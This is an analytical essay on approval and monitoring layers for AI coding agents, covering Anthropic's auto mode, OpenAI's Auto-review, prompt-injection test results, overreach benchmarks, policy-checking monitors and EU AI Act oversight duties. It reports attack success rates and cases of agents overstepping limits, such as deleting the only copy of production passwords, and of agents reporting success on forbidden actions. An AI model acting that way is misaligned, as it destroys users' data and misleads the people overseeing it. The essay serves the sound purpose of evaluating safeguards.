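Anthropic doesn't publish the number of sessions. With 100 in each group, the result would be about six harmful sessions against two, which could easily be due to chance. With several thousand in each group, the same difference in rates couldn't easily be due to chance. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the grading model agreed with people, or whether the model could tell which mode a session had used. Blocked calls in a session's record would reveal that it had used auto mode.

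At least one bias probably makes auto mode look worse than it is. The agent runs for longer without interruption in this mode, so it has more chances to do damage in each session.

Even if the difference is real, it shows only that auto mode did better than manual approval. Anthropic gives no figure for sessions that bypassed permissions, so this data doesn't show how much harm manual approval prevents, if any.

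### Prompt injection with and without a reviewer

Anthropic also commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test coding agents with and without a model reviewer. The company used 72 scenarios with planted instructions and ran each one ten times. Anthropic had no access to the scenarios. An attack counted as successful if it would have led to irreversible harm outside the test, such as leaked data or financial fraud.

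| Agent and mode | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, auto mode | 0% |
| Anthropic's latest models, permissions bypassed | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, full access | 19.03% |

The Claude results can't show that auto mode helped. Zero successes in 720 attempts is compatible with any true success rate up to roughly 0.4%, a rate at which 720 attempts would still produce no successes about one time in 18. The rate measured without auto mode was 0.09%, and at that rate 720 attempts would produce no successes about half the time.

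The average of 0.09% is consistent with two successes in 2,160 attempts (720 for each of three models). If auto mode also faced 2,160 attempts and prevented nothing, there would still have been about a one in seven chance that none succeeded. Trajectory Labs would have needed roughly 50,000 attempts with the reviewer and another 50,000 without it to show reliably that a reviewer halves a rate this low.

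These calculations treat every attempt as independent. With only 72 different scenarios, the test provides even less information about new kinds of attack.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, the percentages correspond to 137 successful attacks with full access and 42 with Auto-review, a reduction of 69%. The difference is unlikely to be chance, even if all ten runs of a scenario always ended the same way and the comparison were really about 14 scenarios against 4. But full access also removes Codex's sandbox, so the test doesn't show how much of the reduction came from the reviewer and how much from the sandbox.

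The test also doesn't show that auto mode is a better reviewer than Auto-review. The Claude models resisted more attacks with no reviewer than GPT-5.6 Sol did with one, so the reviewers can't explain most of the gap between the two companies.

Trajectory Labs optimised the attacks against an older Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7. This could have made them more effective against Claude than against GPT, or less effective if Anthropic had since trained its models to resist similar attacks. The researchers also connected all the agents to the browser through their own software, which left out the protections in each company's browser extension. OpenAI's models did worse on the browser tasks, so the 5.83% may overstate the risk for people who use OpenAI's own extension.

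The test covered versions available on 17 July, and Anthropic acknowledges that a newer version of Auto-review could change the result. No test of a newer version appears to have been published.

The Decoder reports a similar result from Anthropic's own tests. No attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, but the result applies only with auto mode on. Zero successes in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%.

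When Anthropic announced the Trajectory Labs result, Willison wrote that he would "love to believe" the company had solved the problem. Later that month, Willison (2026) described an attack by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who claims it works against Opus 5 in auto mode 80% of the time. In a few cases, the agent tried to stop the harmful code but auto mode blocked the attempt, so a reviewer can also prolong harm.

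### Overreach in four coding agents

Most overreach involves no attacker. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang et al., 2026) measured such overreach with 500 harmless requests that an agent could fulfil without exceeding its authority. In one, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder containing two junk files, two project files and `.env.old`, the only copy of some production passwords. A careful agent deletes the junk and asks about the rest. In the paper's illustration, three of the four coding agents deleted the passwords.

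The researchers ran the same three models in four harnesses and used fixed rules to detect overreach. These are the shares of runs in which the agent overreached:

| Harness | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% | 69.9% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% | 71.6% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% | 73.5% |
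| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% | 74.8% |

All three models overreached least in OpenHands, an open-source harness. Its agents also completed the most tasks, so they didn't avoid overreach simply by doing less.

Qu and colleagues attribute the differences to permission design, describing OpenHands as a harness that asks before it continues and the other three as permissive. But according to their appendix, they switched off interactive confirmation in the harnesses so the runs could proceed unattended. Claude Code ran with its permission checks skipped, and Codex ran with full access and never asked for approval. Because the experiment ran without consent requests, it can't show how much they reduce overreach.

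Something else about the harnesses must explain the gap, such as their standing instructions to the model, their tools or how readily the agent stops to report. So if two products have different permission gates and different rates of overreach, the gates may contribute little to the difference.

The 27.7% for Sonnet in Claude Code is doubtful. The paper reports that 8.8% of the 500 runs for this combination, or 44, included at least one critical violation, but it counts only 14 critical violations in total. The figures would fit about 160 runs. OpenHands still did better with the other two models, whose figures don't have this problem.

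In one OpenHands run, GLM-4.6 deleted a folder that contained a database script needed for legal compliance and a file marked "do not delete". The prompt had listed which files were off limits. Requiring the user's approval before deletions would at least have given the user a chance to object.

Qu and colleagues also tested whether stating the limits in the prompt helps. When they removed a paragraph stating what the user had authorised from 76 scenarios, overreach in Claude Code rose from 3.9% to 15.8% with Sonnet and from 0% to 17.1% with GLM-4.6. In the full set of 500 scenarios, where many other details also varied, the effect with GLM-4.6 shrank to 2.6 percentage points and was no longer statistically significant. Clear limits probably help, but how much depends heavily on the task.

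### Do checks help or hinder the task?

In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) found that a stricter monitor made an airline's customer-service agent more useful. The airline's tools carry out any correctly formatted call, even one that company policy forbids. If the agent cancels a non-refundable booking, for example, it receives no error message and may report success. In 78% of the failures with GPT-4o-mini, the database ended up wrong without any tool reporting an error.

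The researchers wrote four rules that check a call against the database before it runs. For example, one blocks a cancellation unless the booking qualifies for it. With these rules, the agent's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. Repeating the experiment with three times as many runs showed a similar increase, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The agent also became more consistent, completing 26% of tasks in all five attempts, up from 8% without the rules.

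A forbidden cancellation breaks the policy and also ruins the task. If a rule blocks it, the agent can still reach the right outcome. Most of the improvement came from the 26 tasks in which a rule blocked something. In the other 24, the change was small enough to be due to chance.

Almost all the benefit came from the cancellation rule, which blocked 161 calls, all correctly. Only 2 of the baggage rule's 42 blocks were correct. When Reddy and colleagues removed the baggage rule from a larger set of rules, the agent completed more tasks.

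A block also doesn't guarantee that the agent recovers. In one task, the agent repeatedly ran into the same rule and failed all five attempts. With the rules, the stronger GPT-5.2 did worse on three tasks, although its overall success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%. The researchers didn't repeat the GPT-5.2 experiment.

Rules added no benefit in a retail test where the tools already refused forbidden calls. The success rate fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, a difference that could be due to chance, and a mistake in one rule blocked some valid calls. The airline result may also be too favourable, because Reddy and colleagues evaluated their rules on only one set of 50 tasks.

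*Think Before You Act* (2026) introduces JevAct, a broader kind of check, and tests it on more models. JevAct combines ordinary code with a small model that answers yes-or-no questions about a proposed call, such as whether the user asked for it. If a check fails, the agent gets feedback and up to two chances to revise. After that, its next proposal runs without a check, so JevAct can't guarantee that the agent won't take a forbidden action.

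The clearest gains came in 114 telecom support tasks. All eight models became more reliable, and the share of tasks they completed in all three attempts rose by an average of 17 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 39.5% to 80.7%, and the newer Opus 5.5 from 74.6% to 82.5%. But these tasks mainly test whether an agent gives up too early, and one of JevAct's checks is for troubleshooting steps the agent hasn't tried, so the gain is in persistence more than in safety. The gain also disappeared when a different model played the customer.

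In the airline tasks, where the policy check matters more, four of six models became more reliable and two became less reliable. On a third benchmark, which has no written policy, the number of tasks completed in all three attempts rose at least slightly for all nine models, but the number completed in at least one attempt fell for five of them.

Some of the benefit may come from giving the agent a second chance rather than from the check's judgement. In a test of this, JevAct flagged every change once, whether or not anything was wrong with it. With GPT-4.1 as the airline agent, this made almost no difference, while the real check raised the share of tasks completed in all three attempts from 26% to 40%. With gpt-oss-120b, however, flagging every change helped as much as the real check.

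JevAct's questions also missed many errors. Of 260 labelled calls from development runs, 101 were wrong, and 42 of those violated none of the questions. The questions came from the company's policy, so they often didn't cover what the particular customer wanted.

### Delay, blocked work and interruptions

Manual approval is burdensome mainly because it takes up people's time. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex stops for a person about 200 times less often with Auto-review than with manual approval. In their snapshot of 10,000 actions, the user would have had to answer 720 requests under manual approval and 3 with Auto-review. At the 8 seconds per decision that Yan's participants averaged, 720 answers would take 96 minutes. The agent would wait far longer if the user was away from the screen.

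A model reviewer also causes delay, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes how much. The general language model in Yang's test took more than a second per verdict. At one second each, 720 reviews would add 12 minutes across the 10,000 actions, but a person would not have to spend that time at the screen.

Running the reviewer costs money too. Anthropic says its reviewer uses a small number of extra tokens (the units of text that models process and companies charge for), and in August it stopped charging subscribers on most plans for them. *Think Before You Act* estimates that JevAct's small model cost less than a fifth of a cent per airline task, while using GPT-4.1 or Claude Haiku 4.5 for the same questions cost between 1.3 and 2.3 cents. These figures exclude the agent's own costs, which rise when it has to revise a call.

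It is harder to measure how much legitimate work reviewers block. According to Trębacz and colleagues, Codex finds an acceptable alternative after more than half of denials. The remaining denials may have stopped both harmful actions and useful work.

At Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions include at least one denial. Anthropic presents this as evidence that auto mode is "doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks". This figure can't show that, because it doesn't separate correct denials from mistaken ones.

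Anthropic also reports that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests. Fewer interruptions may explain some of this. But people who adopt auto mode may already be the heaviest users of coding agents, and the number of pull requests doesn't measure their size or quality.

### Separating the layer from the model

Companies often release a better model and a better monitoring or consent layer at about the same time, which makes their effects easy to confuse. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5, which reports the model's safety tests, says its largest gains in agent safety over Opus 4.8 were in resistance to prompt injection. Comparing Opus 4.8 without auto mode to Opus 5 with it would therefore make auto mode seem more effective than it is.

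To isolate the layer's effect, researchers should run the same model on the same tasks in the same harness, with the layer on and off. Repeating this with several models also lets them measure the effect of a better model. Anthropic did this for browser agents around the release of Opus 4.5. An automated attacker that adapted to the agent's responses had 100 attempts in each test environment. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

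| Model | No safeguards | Old safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

Replacing Sonnet 4.5 with Opus 4.5 cut successful attacks by 42% when neither had safeguards. Adding the improved safeguards to Opus 4.5 cut them by 83%. The safeguards had a larger effect than the change of model, and they helped all four models. Each figure is based on between 2,200 and 3,200 attempts, so chance can't explain these differences. But Anthropic tested its own product, and the test covered only prompt injection.

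The safeguards may help less against a persistent attacker. VentureBeat reports that when Opus 4.6 operated a graphical interface, at least one attack succeeded within 200 attempts in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all the attacks even without safeguards.

Wu and colleagues compared approval layers on a wider range of harm, using 682 coding tasks in which the obvious way to fulfil a request does damage, such as leaking a password or deleting data. Some tasks contained planted instructions, while others depended only on the agent's own mistakes. An agent running on GLM-5.3-Flash caused harm in 19.7% of tasks with no approval layer and in 6.7% with Caper, the researchers' monitor that tries out each command first.

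Caper also lowered the share of tasks that the agent completed safely, from 57.4% to 48.6%. It prevented about 88 harmful outcomes and about 60 safe completions, though harm is much rarer in ordinary work.

Auto mode, with the substitute reviewer model, reduced harm to 14.8% and safe completions to 44.0%. This comparison isolates the effect of auto mode less well than the one for Caper does, because auto mode ran inside Claude Code while the unprotected agent ran in a different harness. Qu and colleagues' results suggest that changing the harness alone can alter how often an agent overreaches.

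The choice of model mattered more than any of these layers. Without an approval layer, the harm rate was 52.7% with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the agent and 19.7% with GLM-5.3-Flash. A gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Protections for agents become harder to test as models improve, because the unprotected agent may do nothing wrong. *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security* (2026) reports 288 test sessions in which Claude Opus 5.5 encountered attackers' instructions meant to mislead it. The agent completed every task and never proposed an unauthorised action, even without protection, so the researchers couldn't measure whether their security layer worked. A useful test has to include situations in which the unprotected agent sometimes fails.

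The best way to compare harm in real use would be to assign the permission mode at random. A company could turn auto mode on for a random half of new users a few weeks before the rest, while keeping the model the same. People could then grade the harm in a random sample of all sessions, not just flagged ones, without knowing which mode each session had used. Some users would switch modes, so the analysis should compare the groups as assigned. Anthropic could have done this when it made auto mode the default in August, but it hasn't reported such a comparison.

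## Should a second model replace the user's approval?

Claude Code now starts by default in auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions, unless someone has chosen otherwise. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026. In September, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, sessions on Enterprise plans and through cloud providers such as Amazon Bedrock still started in manual mode, where the user approves most actions. Version 2.1.283 extended the auto mode default to those sessions. *Claude Code Modes Compared* (Aleinikov, 2026) described auto mode as the default on 28 September. As of 2 December, Anthropic listed it as the starting mode on every plan and provider for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor. Claude Code had reached version 2.1.322 by 12 November, according to the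 *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, so anyone who keeps it up to date has the new default.

Sessions still start in manual mode in these cases:

- A script starts Claude Code without an interactive session and doesn't choose a mode. Claude Code then denies any call that needs approval, unless a rule or the developer's own code approves it.
- The organisation uses Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American law on health data.
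- The agent runs on a model that auto mode doesn't support, such as Opus 4.5.
- An administrator has turned auto mode off, or Anthropic has done so temporarily.
- The user has set manual mode as their own default.

On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week, for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. The safety data it had published came only from Claude Code, so it is weaker evidence about auto mode's safety in other work. OpenAI was more cautious with Codex, where auto-review was off by default when Michael and Roesner tested it in May and June.

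### The case for a model reviewer

The testers in Anthropic's study seemed to pay less attention over a long session, which a model doesn't do. A model can also check details that a busy person might skim. At Anthropic, a user asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a cloud role with full control of the account. Auto mode caught the mismatch, which a person would have noticed only if they knew what that role permits.

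Fewer interruptions also make new kinds of work possible. Trębacz and colleagues point out that nobody can run a team of agents if each one stops every few minutes for permission to make a trivial web request. Manual approval also rules out most work while the user is away. Nuro, an Anthropic customer, runs research agents overnight in auto mode, and its engineers review the finished code changes in the morning.

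Both companies also argue that constant requests drive people to remove the checks altogether. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning with `python`. One configuration file contained a permanent approval for a command that starts another Codex agent without a sandbox or approvals. A sandbox can reduce the number of requests too, but Anthropic considers it high-maintenance because users have to configure each new capability.

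Permanent approvals can also expose passwords. Xataka's *Pulsar “Sí, y no vuelvas a preguntar” en Claude Code parecía inofensivo* reports that when users clicked "don't ask again", Claude Code saved the approved command word for word in a project file, including any password it contained. The security company Apiiro found such passwords in public code repositories. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that the file is meant to stay on the user's computer, and recommended auto mode while Anthropic works on a fix. But the flaw is in how Claude Code stores approvals, and Anthropic could fix that without handing the decisions to a model.

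The argument about switched-off checks is a stronger reason to offer auto mode than to make it the default. People who had set bypass mode as their default keep it, although Claude Code may ask them once whether they want to change. The new default mainly affects people who had never changed the setting and would otherwise have started in manual mode. It may stop some of them from looking for bypass mode, but Anthropic didn't report in its announcement how many users moved to auto mode from each of the other modes.

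### The case against

A reviewer can only estimate what the user would permit. Xataka's *Claude Code guardaba tu correo para saber quién eres* describes an agent that disclosed personal data based on a guess. Some websites, including the American financial regulator's database of company filings, ask automated visitors for a contact address. Claude Code had its users' email addresses from their logins, and the model supplied them without asking. Some users would have been happy with this, but they had provided their addresses for another purpose. Xataka doesn't report which permission mode they were using, so the case isn't evidence that a reviewer approved the disclosure. Still, Anthropic's first remedy was to have Claude Code ask users before sending their addresses.

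One reply is that auto mode users have given permission in advance, as an employer might let an assistant make small purchases. This is convincing when the user deliberately turned auto mode on, but less so when it is the default, because a terminal user may know about it only from a notice at the top of one session. Auto mode also nudges Claude to keep working without asking clarifying questions, so users get fewer chances to explain what they want.

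It is also hard to tell why a reviewer made a decision, and Michael and Roesner criticise commercial agents for this lack of transparency. Claude Code can print its full list of default rules, and OpenAI has published Auto-review's code, but a list of rules doesn't show how a model will apply them to a particular command. In Anthropic's March design, the reviewer also writes no reasoning for calls that pass the quick filter, so there is none to examine if one of them turns out to be harmful.

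The reviewer may also miss the same problems as the agent. Claude Code's reviewer is Sonnet 5 by default, and if that model is unavailable, the agent's own model may review the agent's actions. OpenAI argues that a separate reviewer isn't under the same pressure to complete the task. Removing that pressure helps, but not when both models lack information about who owns a file.

In Ji and colleagues' test of ambiguous maintenance tasks, the agent ran on Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic was also using for the reviewer that spring. The reviewer might have done so badly there because it made the same errors as the agent, because it lacked information about who owned each job, or both.

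Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving the same actions and information to reviewers from the agent's model family and from other families, then comparing their mistakes. Neither Anthropic's announcement nor Trębacz and colleagues' post reports such a comparison, so the size of the problem is unclear. Trębacz and colleagues did find that more powerful models were better at recognising risks and the user's intentions. In April, Auto-review ran on GPT-5.4 with a low reasoning setting, so there was probably room for improvement.

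A human reviewer isn't fully independent either. In Anthropic's study, the testers were especially likely to approve the dangerous commands that auto mode also allowed.

### Dividing the decisions

Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure personally, but auto mode doesn't enforce this. Its reviewer blocks deployments to live systems by default, but may allow one if the user specifically requests it. The command then runs without the user seeing it first. To review the command first, the user has to switch to manual mode or write a rule that requires approval for that kind of command.

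Dividing the decisions therefore makes sense. Fixed rules can prohibit actions nobody should take, a model can review routine actions, and the user can approve plans and irreversible actions. Researchers have tested some of these parts much better than others.

Fixed prohibitions have the clearest results. Leong's external check and Agent-C, for example, stopped every forbidden call that reached them. In Claude Code, deny rules apply in every mode, and an organisation can put them in managed settings, which employees can't override. But whether a deny rule blocks a command still depends on how the command is written. In an optional mode where Claude writes programs that call its tools, it can run shell commands in forms the rules don't match.

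Plan approval is less well tested. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent studies the project and proposes changes. The user can edit the plan, reject it, or approve it and let the agent continue in auto mode. As Aleinikov points out, plan mode blocks only edits, so the agent can still run shell commands while it plans. The reviewer checks most of these commands by default.

A plan is easier to read than a hundred commands, but it may leave out the detail that makes a step dangerous. A user who approves "delete the old branches" still doesn't know which branches the agent will choose. Users reject many plans, but this doesn't show whether they notice danger. To find out, researchers would have to plant harmful steps in some plans.

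On 21 October, Anthropic began user testing of Claude Duet, an assistant that asks users to approve irreversible actions. According to Soha's *Tin cực vui cho người dùng Claude*, Duet keeps working when the user leaves but asks before it sends a message, makes a payment, signs a document or deletes data. Ordinary users can understand these categories more easily than shell commands.

Yan's experiment gives some reason to doubt this approach, because participants who received fewer requests weren't more careful with them. But some of the overreach in the experiment was minor, so people might be stricter if they were asked only about payments and deletions.

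Claude Ship, which Anthropic launched on 23 November, divides the approval of finished code changes between people and a model. Spargo explains in *Anthropic launches Claude Ship to let AI agents approve code* that a company writes a policy in ordinary language, and the model may approve any changes the policy doesn't reserve for people. Under Anthropic's own policy, updates to written instructions may need no human approval once automated checks pass. Ordinary product changes may need one human reviewer, and the riskiest changes may need two. Another of Ship's agents repairs faulty code but can't approve or merge it.

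Ship can also run in an observe mode, where it only reports the decisions it would make. A company could compare these reports with its engineers' decisions before it lets the model approve anything.

It also matters whether users can overrule the reviewer. If they could overrule every block with one click and answered as Anthropic's testers did, only 137 of the study's 1,053 dangerous commands (13%) would stay blocked, compared with 943 if a refusal by either the user or the reviewer were final. Users would probably be more careful if they knew that the reviewer had objected, but the study didn't test this.

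When Claude Code asks the user what to do after repeated blocks, the user must decide whether to allow an action that the reviewer has just judged dangerous. Users need some way to correct false alarms, but the risk that they will approve a dangerous action is a good reason to have a few deny rules that their approval can't override.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

European law will limit how far some organisations can leave oversight to a model. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that "natural persons" can oversee them effectively during use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for malfunctions, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 26 requires organisations using such a system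 to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Article 14 covers only high-risk systems. These include AI in certain products that already need an independent safety assessment, and AI for uses listed in an annex to the Act, such as recruitment, credit scoring and some police work. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally be covered, while one that edits a company's website or sorts its owner's inbox normally wouldn't. The power to run commands or delete files doesn't by itself make an agent high-risk.

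These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the uses listed in the annex, but an amending law that entered into force in July postponed them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for those uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026).

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems in proportion to their risks, autonomy and context, but it doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. It is stricter about remote biometric identification, where two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it. On a plain reading, a second model could therefore carry out routine checks, but it couldn't replace the human overseer.

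*Article 14 at runtime*, a post on a European Commission forum, argues for a stricter reading. It gives the example of an agent with permission to read, export and delete data, whose calls each look harmless but together amount to data theft. The post therefore calls for a recorded decision to permit, deny or refer to a person every consequential action. This is one advocate's interpretation, and the post concedes that the Act doesn't prescribe a technical design. It also points readers to an open-source tool for doing this.

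In the comments, Remy Wehrung objects that the first question is why anyone gave the agent all three permissions. Wehrung adds that regulators don't supervise banks by reviewing every employee's keystrokes. Henri Sirkkavaara replies that banks do score every transaction automatically and refer a small share to people. Article 14 appears to allow a similar arrangement for agents, as long as the people reviewing the referrals have the time and knowledge to judge them.
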